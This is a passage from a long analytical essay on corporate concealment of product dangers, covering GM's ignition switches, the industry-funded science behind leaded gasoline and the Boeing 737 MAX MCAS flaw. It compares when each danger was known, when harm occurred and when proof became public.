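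The number of deaths within the delay also depends on the date chosen. Of the people whose deaths GM described in its agreement, six died after June 2007 in crashes where airbags failed, but only one of them died after spring 2012. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by 2015, but the compensation fund it set up for victims ended with a count of 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

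### What a bought part can show

Hood's comparison proved that the part had changed, although every document he had seen and every GM witness indicated that it had not. Even if GM left the 2006 change out of the papers it produced and DeGiorgio forgot it, the company could not retrieve the switches from every salvage yard in America or withhold them as privileged.

Hood needed access only to an old switch, a new one, and instruments to measure and X-ray them. After the recall, the editor of an engineering magazine did part of the same job with a steering column from a junkyard (Teschler, in *What's inside GM's recalled ignition switch*, shows the dismantled switch). But an outsider also needs a reason to compare those two parts out of the thousands in a car. Hood got his from the data recorder and from a family willing to sue.

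He could not determine from the measurements who had changed the plunger, or when. "We never found that out during the course of the Melton's litigation," he said. The difference between the two parts also did not prove that it had caused a particular crash. GM's engineers thought a stiffer switch would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because the key was also within reach of a knee.

GM had measured the weak switches with its fish scales about six months before Cooper called Hood. But it could not explain why the switches in later cars were better, and it was using that as a reason to wait. Hood's X-rays supplied the explanation. They also led to DeGiorgio being questioned about the difference under oath, and gave GM's own lawyers a reason to fear a jury. Even then GM took another nine months to announce a recall. In June 2013, while its investigator waited for the company's expert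 to check Hood's findings, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt ran into trees with the key in the Accessory position.

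## Leaded gasoline: independent measurement against industry-funded science

Anyone could buy leaded gasoline and analyse it, just as Hood could buy a new ignition switch, and General Motors was behind both products. In December 1921, its researchers found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped an engine from knocking. GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey later sold the compound through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation, which left the word "lead" off the label.

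GM received warnings before leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes letters from several scientists, including one who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research at GM, replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

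The danger in the factories became front-page news in October 1924, when workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within a week. Kovarik's figures for all the plants that made the lead additive total at least 19 deaths, while Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline.

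Nobody had established what small amounts of lead from exhaust would do to people who breathed them for years. The US Bureau of Mines had tested exhaust on animals for GM, under a contract that let the company control the results and when they were released. The bureau published its findings at GM's urging on 31 October 1924, in the middle of the scandal. It called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had refused GM's offer to study the additive because he wanted more freedom than the company would give him.

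### Kehoe's rule

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought together more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health. Critics of leaded gasoline could cite a long medical record on lead, but they had no measurements of how exhaust affected the public. Most of the data came from the companies or the Bureau of Mines.

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati, spoke for the industry. GM had hired him the year before to investigate the poisonings at its Dayton plant. He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". A New York hospital doctor proposed the opposite rule, that the companies should withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. *Clair Patterson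 and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) treats Kehoe's speech as the start of four decades of inaction.

Neither rule is easy to apply. Nobody can prove that a substance is completely harmless, as the industry's defenders were still pointing out in 1975. But under Kehoe's rule sales continue during the research, so the seller gains from every year the question stays open. Alan Loeb, a historian on whom Nriagu relies, points out that this protected Ethyl whether or not the lead was harmful. The company would have been right to sell a harmless product, and if the product was harmful, the public would bear the harm during the long time it took to prove it.

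The case for waiting also depended on how much the country would lose without lead. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, although his own laboratory had found other ways to stop knock. Kovarik calls this deceit. Midgley had calculated in 1923 that the additive could bring in about $36 million a year. His false claim that lead had no substitute, rather than anything said about its toxicity, was perhaps the plainest concealment in the whole affair.

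A seven-member committee appointed by the Surgeon General reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. It warned that wider use might create different conditions and that small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause disease, and it asked for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service declined to fund further work, following Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for it. Sales resumed that June.

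### A laboratory with no rivals

The industry built and equipped the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati for Kehoe and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. According to Needleman, almost all the money for lead research over the next fifty years came from industry, and most of it went to Kehoe. Cigarette companies also paid for research that suited them, but independent scientists such as Doll published findings against them from the start.

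In his *Statement Concerning the Hygienic Aspects of Lead in the Human Environment* (1966), Kehoe acknowledged that the makers and distributors of the additive had paid for most of the research. He argued that universities and government had almost no laboratories for such work in the 1920s, and that a company should pay to find out what its product does. The second argument is a good one, but a company can pay for research without choosing who does it, as DuPont later did with the C8 Science Panel.

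From 1937 Kehoe's laboratory had human subjects swallow measured doses of lead, in some cases for up to four years, and from 1950 it had others breathe lead dust. These were probably the most relevant experiments anyone had done. In 1966 Kehoe wrote that he had not published the full results because the data were so extensive, and that he planned a long monograph. For nearly thirty years, other scientists had to judge the experiments from articles and summaries alone.

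A research monopoly can therefore keep a danger hidden even if the company has no incriminating memo. Nobody else could check Kehoe's conclusions against comparable data, and nobody did the studies most likely to contradict him. None of the histories used here cites a document showing that Ethyl knew low exposure was harming people, but the company did know that the question was open. Kehoe himself stated that those involved had recognised from the earliest days that lead from tailpipes might become the industry's most serious health problem.

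### Normal and natural

Kehoe first made his name by correcting a leading specialist, who had claimed in 1924 that people had no lead in their bodies unless industry had exposed them to it. Kehoe used more sensitive methods and found lead in ordinary people's food, blood and urine. Even Clair Patterson, the geochemist who became his main opponent, credits him with this in *Lead Pollution*, an essay from the late 1960s.

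To find out how much of this lead came from industry, Kehoe needed people without industrial exposure. He began with workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive. When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated building, he went to a farming village in Mexico, where he again found lead in everyone. But the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had reported this himself, but thought that well-used dishes released very little lead. He concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body, and in *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (1960) he called its presence there inevitable.

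Kehoe measured common lead levels and treated them as natural. Suppose a garage mechanic has 30 units of lead in his body and a supposedly unexposed villager has 20. Comparing them suggests that the garage added 10 units to a natural 20. But if a person in a clean world would have had 0.2, both men are heavily contaminated, and the comparison misses most of the contamination.

Two further principles made the common level look safe. The first was that lead poisoning had a threshold, which Kehoe put at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood for infants and young children. He counted only recognisable illness as poisoning, so his figures would not have included a child who was merely a little slower at school. The second was that the body reached an equilibrium with lead. His subjects eventually excreted about as much lead as they absorbed, and he inferred that their bodies were coping,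 although a body can also reach this balance at a harmful level.

### Lead in the wrong place

Patterson began measuring lead because he wanted to know the age of the Earth; he had no interest in public health at the time. Uranium decays into lead at known rates. One form (or *isotope*) of uranium decays into lead-206, and another decays faster into lead-207. A chemist can count the atoms in a rock to work out how long the decay has been going on. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* describes how Patterson did this with a meteorite from Arizona, assuming that meteorites and the inner planets had formed together. He arrived at about 4.55 billion years, which Moseman's *This Caltech Scientist's Legacy Is a Less Toxic World* gives as the modern estimate.

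The work was difficult because stray lead from the laboratory air, chemicals and water kept getting into Patterson's samples. He filtered the air, purified the water and chemicals, and had his staff wear gowns and masks. He also wanted to know where all the lead came from, while most chemists would have been satisfied with getting rid of it.

Isotopes also helped, because lead from different ores contains them in different proportions. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of Patterson's findings, reports that he and two colleagues compared lead from Los Angeles air, gasoline sold in San Diego and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen in northern California. All three had the same mix of isotopes, which differed from the mix in lead deposited on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times. The match could not prove how the lead had reached the mountain, but dust from local rocks could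 not easily explain it.

Patterson also needed older, less polluted samples for comparison. Deep ocean water had been away from the surface since before most of the pollution, while the upper layers contained about five times as much lead as they naturally would. In Greenland, where each year's snow lies on top of the last, he and his colleagues cut the ice into dated slices. Lead in the ice was already 25 times its natural level at the start of the Industrial Revolution and rose to 150 times the natural level over the next two centuries. It tripled in the two decades from about 1940.

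### The 1965 estimates

No living person could show what an uncontaminated body contained, so Patterson had to calculate it. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. Plants take up calcium more readily than heavy metals, and the animals that eat them do the same, so the ratio rises at each step of the food chain. Patterson estimated the size of these steps from barium, a metal that he used as a stand-in for lead, and arrived at a ratio of 500,000 to 1 for uncontaminated mammals. An adult has roughly a kilogram of calcium. The sum is then

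natural lead ≈ 1,000 g ÷ 500,000 = 0.002 g, or 2 milligrams

He estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, or some 200 milligrams. In the later essay he wrote "several hundred". The Caltech summary also gives his estimates of how much lead entered the bloodstream each day.

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | City dweller, 1965 (micrograms a day) |
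|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |

The city dweller's total was about 30 times the natural intake. About a third of it came from the air, but gasoline contributed more than that because lead from exhaust also settled on crops. A heavy smoker absorbed another 10 micrograms because farmers had sprayed tobacco with lead arsenate.

Americans had an average blood lead of 0.25 parts per million, more than 25 times the natural level, which Patterson put below 0.01. Doctors recognised poisoning from about 0.5 to 0.8, only about two to three times the average. Patterson concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". That went further than his evidence. He had shown very convincingly that people were contaminated, but he had not examined any of them for illness. He argued that harm increases gradually with dose, so a population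 with about half the blood lead at which doctors recognised poisoning was unlikely to be unharmed.

The journal sent the manuscript to Kehoe for review. He recommended publication because he thought readers should see how wrong its author was, and he called the reasoning about natural lead "remarkably naive". Christian Warren, a historian of lead poisoning, wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago* that the article weakened the industry's position only slightly at first but eventually undermined it.

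Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart before a Senate subcommittee in June 1966. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that motorists or traffic policemen were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. He added that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the war, even as traffic grew. Needleman attributes the fall at least partly to the choice of sites, because the early samples had come more often from industrial areas. Patterson cited figures from a separate national sampling network that showed lead rising in the same city. When asked whether doctors agreed that low levels were harmless, Kehoe replied that not many people would be as certain as he was.

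### Contracts and committees

After the 1965 article, visitors from Ethyl offered Patterson research money which, he said, was meant to "buy me out". He answered with a lecture predicting that science would shut their operations down. His long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and a large one with the American Petroleum Institute then ended without renewal. Some of Caltech's trustees tried to get him dismissed, but Caltech kept him. Needleman takes this account from a letter Patterson wrote to him in 1992, so it relies on one man's memory of events more than 25 years earlier. The order of events also does not prove why the contracts ended.

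Patterson's exclusion from an official panel is easier to check. In 1970 the National Academy of Sciences set out to review airborne lead for the government. It left out Patterson and two other prominent scientists who took the danger seriously, John Goldsmith and Harry Schroeder. According to Needleman, an Academy employee told a reporter that Goldsmith and Schroeder might have disrupted the committee's work. The consultants included Kehoe and scientists from Ethyl and DuPont. A DuPont employee who had long maintained that tetraethyl lead was harmless got the job of drafting the sections on adult illness and lead additives.

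The panel reported in 1972 that no conclusive data showed that lead in the air, at the levels found in most places, raised the lead in people's blood. Patterson was on the committee for the Academy's next report, in 1980. He still disagreed with the majority and got his dissent printed as a chapter. Needleman admired Patterson and fought the same industry himself, so his portrait of the panel is partisan, but the panel's membership and the authorship of its chapters are matters of record.

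### Why it took forty years

Patterson worked with seawater, snow and fuel from a filling station, so he needed neither Ethyl's files nor a court order. Independent measurements, such as those from Greenland ice, can establish a danger date but not a knowledge date, because they don't show what executives had read.

Forty years passed between the Surgeon General's conference and Patterson's article. After the Public Health Service stopped funding lead research in 1926, few scientists outside the industry had money to work on it. Measurement was also difficult, because laboratories were so contaminated that chemists could not have recognised a natural level of lead. More public money in 1930 would not have solved this problem, which Patterson overcame with a clean room only because his work in geology required it.

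But it might have paid for a study of lead and learning in schoolchildren, which did not require one. Patterson also blamed the habits of public health officials, who had made their reputation by preventing lead poisoning in factories and still thought of it as a workers' disease. Slight harm to nearly everyone is also hard for doctors to notice, because it does not fill a hospital ward with patients.

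People even forgot the debate of the 1920s. Kovarik found that none of the lawyers in the 1974 lawsuits over removing lead from gasoline knew about it. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper itself had reported the earlier bans.

### Children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, the physician whose history of the Kehoe dispute is quoted above, produced the evidence of harm that Patterson lacked. Blood mainly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, so in the 1970s he asked first- and second-grade children in two towns near Boston for their shed milk teeth. Of these children, 2,335 gave one, and none had a diagnosis of lead poisoning. After exclusions, he compared 58 children from the highest tenth for tooth lead with 100 from the lowest tenth.

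The results appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1979. The high-lead group averaged about four points lower on an intelligence test, after Needleman adjusted for factors such as parents' intelligence and education. Teachers had also rated more than 2,000 of the children without knowing their lead levels. The more lead in a child's teeth, the more often the teacher described the child as distractible or disorganised. Earlier blood tests on some of the high-lead children had averaged about 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres, less than half Kehoe's threshold.

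A comparison like this cannot rule out every other difference between families, and critics attacked Needleman's choice of which children to exclude and which differences to adjust for. In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for companies in a lawsuit over lead waste in Midvale, Utah, in which Needleman was to testify for the government. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared him in 1992. Federal investigators later criticised errors in the paper but also found no misconduct. By 1998, according to Needleman, better studies had found effects on children at lower and lower levels of lead.

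### Taking the lead out

The phase-out began before the study of teeth. EPA issued its first health-based limits on lead in gasoline in 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld them in 1976. The court held that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm, which came close to rejecting Kehoe's rule. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, an account by participants, names Needleman among the scientists whose support made the rules possible, along with Goldsmith, whom the Academy had left off its panel.

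Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to reduce smog. To protect the converters as well as people's health, the US Environmental Protection Agency required filling stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. Gasoline had contained about 2.2 grams of lead a gallon before 1970. The average in leaded grades fell to about 1 gram by 1981 and below 0.1 gram by 1987, and the United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

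Needleman gives the average blood lead of American children as 15 micrograms per 100 millilitres in 1978 and 3.6 twenty years later. The European medical position paper *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension* reports that adult levels fell from 13.1 in the late 1970s to 0.93 in 2017–2020. Lead was also disappearing from paint, food cans and water pipes, so its removal from gasoline cannot account for the whole decline.

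*Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) reports lead levels in 47 hair samples from the Salt Lake City area, dating from 1916 to 2024. Volunteers gave fresh hair and some of their own from childhood. A few found their ancestors' hair in family scrapbooks, according to the University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair*. Average lead was 43 parts per million before 1960 and 60.5 in the 1960s. It fell to 14.9 in the 1980s and 2.3 in the 2000s, and has averaged 0.5 since 2020.

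Scientific American's *A century of hair clippings show lead exposure rates have plummeted* calls the study small, and most decades have fewer than eleven samples. The area also had two large lead smelters, in Murray and Midvale, where smelting ended around the time regulation began. The smelters probably explain much of the lead in the oldest hair, some of which dates from before leaded gasoline. Lead collects mainly on the surface of a hair, so the roughly hundredfold fall in hair lead reflects how much cleaner people's surroundings have become. The national fall in adults' blood lead, by a factor of about 14, is a better guide to how much less lead now reaches the brain.

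## The Boeing 737 MAX: crash investigators, reporters and Congress

The flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX brought down two new airliners within five months, whereas lead from exhaust harmed people too gradually for doctors to notice a group of patients. Each airliner carried a recorder that logged its sensors and controls, and investigators had good evidence of the danger about a week after the first crash, long before outsiders read the company's files.

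The MAX was a 1960s design with larger new engines. Boeing was in a hurry because development was nine months behind a rival Airbus model. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and airlines began flying passengers on it that May.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX's engines sat farther forward on the wing than those of older 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. An aircraft that meets the air too steeply can stall, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would still feel like an older 737 to its pilots. If the nose rose too far, MCAS automatically swivelled the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

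MCAS relied on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the fuselage measures it, but MCAS used only one. If that vane gave a falsely high reading, the software would push the nose down in ordinary flight.

A Seattle Times article by Dominic Gates, published on 17 March 2019 and now on The Pulitzer Prizes' website, described the safety analysis that Boeing gave the FAA. The analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the most that MCAS could move the tail, out of a physical maximum of just under 5. Flight tests showed that this was too little, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees without correcting the figure throughout the analysis. The analysis also did not account for MCAS resetting itself whenever a pilot countered it, which allowed it to push again. Two pushes of 2.5 degrees would move the tail to its physical maximum if the pilot did not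 correct them.

The low figure affected how seriously engineers took a failure. In normal flight they rated a false activation as "major", meaning it might distress people on board but not kill them. A system with that rating may usually depend on one sensor. In a steep, banked descent they rated it "hazardous", meaning a few passengers might die. Such a failure must have a probability below one in ten million, and designers normally use at least two sensors to achieve that, but Boeing used one. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, said the software could simply have compared the readings from the two vanes. On the aircraft that crashed first, the readings differed by about 20 degrees while it was still taxiing.

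Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because it would act only in extreme situations. The company also had a financial reason to keep training short. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 on order and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

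On 30 March 2016, the managers of the MAX programme approved the stronger version of MCAS. Within hours Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### What employees said before the crashes

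Most of the entries below come from the committee's report. The messages of November 2016 became public separately.

| Date | What happened inside Boeing |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system |
| December 2015 | An engineer asks whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS |
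| June 2016 | After a test flight, engineers ask about false sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly |
| November 2016 | Forkner tells a colleague that he has unknowingly misled regulators |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the two vanes does not work on most MAX aircraft |

FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will react to this kind of fault within four seconds. Boeing recorded the pilot's slow reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It found no record of sending them to the FAA and said it did not have to. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, later said he had always known that a runaway tail would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene, but the test was about how quickly they would do so. One run by one pilot is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it gave Boeing a good reason to test more of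 them, especially after it made MCAS stronger.

In the 2013 note, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The note is evidence of motive, but it does not describe a danger.

Emails from June 2016 came much closer to predicting the accidents. One engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who kept struggling against MCAS might end up "in a large mistrim". A mistrim is a tail position that pushes the nose hard up or down, which is how the first crash happened.

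Forkner sent his messages on 15 November 2016, after a simulator session in which MCAS activated at much lower speeds than he had told the FAA it would. "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," he wrote to Patrik Gustavsson, another technical pilot. Gustavsson replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Two months later Forkner asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training as well.

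Several of the people who raised or heard these concerns were *authorized representatives*, Boeing employees who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. At least four of them knew about the simulator result, and none told the agency. In a second Seattle Times article, published in May 2019 and available on The Pulitzer Prizes' website, Gates and Mike Baker reported that the FAA had stopped dealing with these employees directly and let Boeing's managers decide what to present to it. Boeing removed one senior engineer from the MAX programme after he insisted on stricter tests of fire protection around the engines. None of the people interviewed for that article had worked on MCAS, so it is evidence only of the general atmosphere. A 2016 Boeing survey supports that evidence: 39 per cent of the representatives who replied felt undue pressure.

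Lack of knowledge, as well as pressure, kept employees from reporting the danger. When one representative asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately, and an engineer who believed that would have seen nothing to report. Knowledge was also scattered, as at GM. Teal approved the stronger MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly.

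In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, wrote to the general manager of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He was worried about tired workers and rushed production rather than software, and he wanted the line to stop. By his account, he said at a meeting in July that the armed forces would halt work in such conditions, and the manager answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

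### The first crash and the first notices

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished vane to a nearly new MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The vane gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the tail motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

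The next crew took off from Jakarta the following morning, knowing nothing about MCAS or the switches that had saved the earlier flight. Each time the captain used his thumb switches to raise the nose, MCAS pushed it down again. After this had happened more than 20 times, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 6 November, Boeing issued a bulletin telling pilots that a false reading could push the nose down repeatedly, and directing them to an existing checklist for a *runaway stabilizer*, a tail that keeps moving without a command. The FAA made a similar notice compulsory the next day and warned of "possible impact with terrain". Neither notice named MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the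 notice did not give pilots a proper understanding of what the system did and should have required training.

Airlines asked for more information, and on 10 November Boeing sent them a message that named MCAS and described how it worked. Most MAX pilots first learned of the system from this message. Boeing sent the message only to its customers, but within 48 hours newspapers were reporting that the software existed and that pilots had not known about it.

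The bulletin of 6 November hinted at another defect, which only a very careful reader would have noticed. It listed a warning that appears when the two vanes disagree, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". The warning should have worked on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on those with an optional display, fewer than one in five. Boeing had known this for over a year and planned to fix it in 2020. Lion Air's manual, dated August 2018, still described the warning as if it worked.

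### 132 days

By mid-November 2018, anyone who followed aviation could learn that a single bad sensor could make a MAX dive. The second crash came on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first. MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which hit the ground six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

The public warning presented the flaw as something pilots could handle. Boeing executives met the union for American Airlines pilots on 27 November and called MCAS "just a little bit of software". They promised a fix in perhaps six weeks and argued that a trained pilot was part of the system. A union official answered that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, shared Boeing's view. He later told the committee that what was discovered about MCAS after the Lion Air crash had not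 alarmed him, because the cockpit was designed to rely on pilots to intervene.

The FAA had also estimated the risk. An analysis dated 3 December predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed MCAS, even with the FAA's notice in force. The agency kept this to itself, and the public learned of it a year later. It may seem incredible that the FAA let the MAX keep flying, but the estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. If the risk is spread evenly, the rate is

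15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years

The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Roughly 350 aircraft would fly about 200 aircraft-years in seven months, which implies about a 2 per cent chance of another crash before the fix. An official who trusted the estimate could have thought the wait tolerable.

The estimate depended on a guess that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation. The committee's staff thought this far too optimistic, given what had happened to Boeing's own test pilot. The fleet's short record also cast doubt on the estimate. The MAX had flown roughly 170 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash, so at the FAA's rate the chance of a crash in that time was about 2 per cent. Yet one had occurred, and the same aircraft had been in serious trouble the night before. The FAA could reply that its notice had since made pilots safer, but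 that would mean it was relying almost entirely on the notice.

The Ethiopian crew tried the remedy in the notice. According to the investigators' preliminary report of April 2019, they used the cut-off switches but could not move the tail by hand at the very high speed the aircraft had by then reached. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing about the switches was not enough to save the aircraft, though a crew that had practised the fault in a simulator might have used them sooner and kept the speed down.

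In the meantime, Boeing resisted more training, proposing on 30 January 2019 that pilots should only have to read about MCAS, which it said did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned on 1 March that reading might not be enough. A draft FAA review had found no breach of the rules in how Boeing had certified MCAS, and Bahrami told the committee's leaders in February that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

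Each body had part of the evidence. The FAA had its estimate of further crashes, but there is no record that Boeing told it about the test pilot who reacted slowly. In February 2019 Boeing gave Forkner's messages to prosecutors, who had opened a criminal investigation. The FAA, which could ground the fleet, did not get the messages for another eight months.

### The newspaper and the grounding

Gates described his reporting in the Pulitzer Prizes interview *'Former Boeing People' and Readers 'Were Universally Angry at What We Had Uncovered'*. FAA engineers told him that many of the staff who certified the MAX first heard of MCAS after the crash. One engineer had noticed that Boeing's safety analysis described MCAS as having about a quarter of the power that Boeing was now telling airlines it had. Gates would not print this without seeing the analysis, and it took him several months to find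 someone who would show it to him at a secret meeting.

Gates sent his findings to Boeing on 6 March 2019 and gave the company until the 17th to respond. The FAA received the details at about the same time. Flight 302 crashed four days later. At first Gates argued for holding the article back because the new crash might have had a different cause. Then he learned that the wreckage showed the tail in its full nose-down position, and the paper published the article as planned.

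Publishing on 6 March would probably not have saved the second aircraft. Even after the second crash, the FAA took three days to ground the MAX, by which time China, Britain, Germany and many others had already done so. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. The next morning, Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two aircraft laid over each other, and a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. New satellite data also suggested that the flight paths were similar. The FAA grounded the fleet at three that afternoon.

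The Seattle Times article proved that the analysis behind the certification contained an outdated figure, but not that anyone had meant to deceive the FAA. A former Boeing engineer told the newspaper that staff sometimes agreed to update such documents later if they thought the change would not make a failure more serious.

### The messages and the hearings

Evidence of what Boeing employees had known became public that autumn. The company gave Forkner's messages to the FAA on 17 October 2019 and to Congress the next day. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive, told senators later that month that he had learned of such a document before the second crash and had relied on the company's lawyers to deal with it. On 30 October the House committee made the test pilot's slow reaction public. More messages came out in January 2020, including one from March 2017 in which Forkner wrote about simulator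 training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

The committee published its report in September 2020, after five hearings, two dozen formal interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. Whistleblowers had also approached the committee directly. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report alone, and its language is often prosecutorial, but hundreds of notes cite the documents behind the findings. The FAA refused to tell the staff which senior agency officials had known about the crash estimate.

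The staff accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" but accepted that the company had no legal duty to share the simulator result, and that authorized representatives did not break the rules every time they stayed silent. They concluded that the rules were at fault if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

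### How long the danger stayed inside

June 2016, when the emails were written, is a reasonable knowledge date because engineers had by then described how the accident could happen. The danger date is November 2018, so the warning delay is 29 months. The proof date is October 2019, so the proof delay is 40 months. If the knowledge date is instead the 2012 simulator test, the delays are about six and seven years.

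Boeing's proof delay is the shortest of the seven if GM's is counted from 2007, when GM had the trooper's report. If GM's is counted from spring 2012, when its engineers traced the airbag failures to the switch, GM's is shorter.

Boeing's delay was short mainly because the aircraft was new and the flaw soon caused harm. The first MAX crashed 17 months after the type entered service. Foreign governments ran both investigations, and Boeing could not withhold the flight recorders as Sumner Simpson had withheld the letters in his vault. If the Lion Air plane's angle-of-attack vane had worked, the questions raised in 2016 might have stayed in Boeing's email for years.

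### The case for Boeing

Boeing maintained that the Lion Air pilots should have recognised a runaway stabilizer and used the standard checklist, as the previous day's crew had done. That crew survived the fault, but they had a third person watching who was not busy flying. Several pilots and engineers told the Seattle Times that the fault also did not look like an ordinary runaway, because the stabilizer moved in bursts and the pilots could briefly reverse it. Pulling back on the control column would normally have stopped the movement, but MCAS disabled that protection. American accident investigators said in September 2019 that Boeing had not allowed for the many other alarms that a faulty vane would set off at the same time.

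The airlines were partly responsible. Indonesian investigators found that photographs meant to show the repair of the vane were of a different aircraft. But both captains were experienced, with more than 5,000 hours each on 737s.

A better argument for Boeing is that parts of the FAA knew about MCAS. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency "was not completely unaware" of it, but that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. Prosecutors also acknowledged that other Boeing employees had briefed some FAA staff, so a company-wide plot to hide MCAS from the agency is unlikely. This does not explain why the group that Forkner dealt with, which set pilot training, was left with the old description.

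### The prosecution

The criminal case concerned that group. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case. Boeing accepted responsibility for what Forkner and Gustavsson had done and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the families of the dead and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty.

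Forkner was the only employee to stand trial. His lawyers said that engineers had never told him about the stronger MCAS, that his messages were about a faulty simulator, and that the government wanted a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of fraud. The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove he had set out to cheat Boeing's customers, but it does not show that the FAA's training group had the right information. Boeing still could not withdraw its admissions, because its agreement forbade the company to contradict them.

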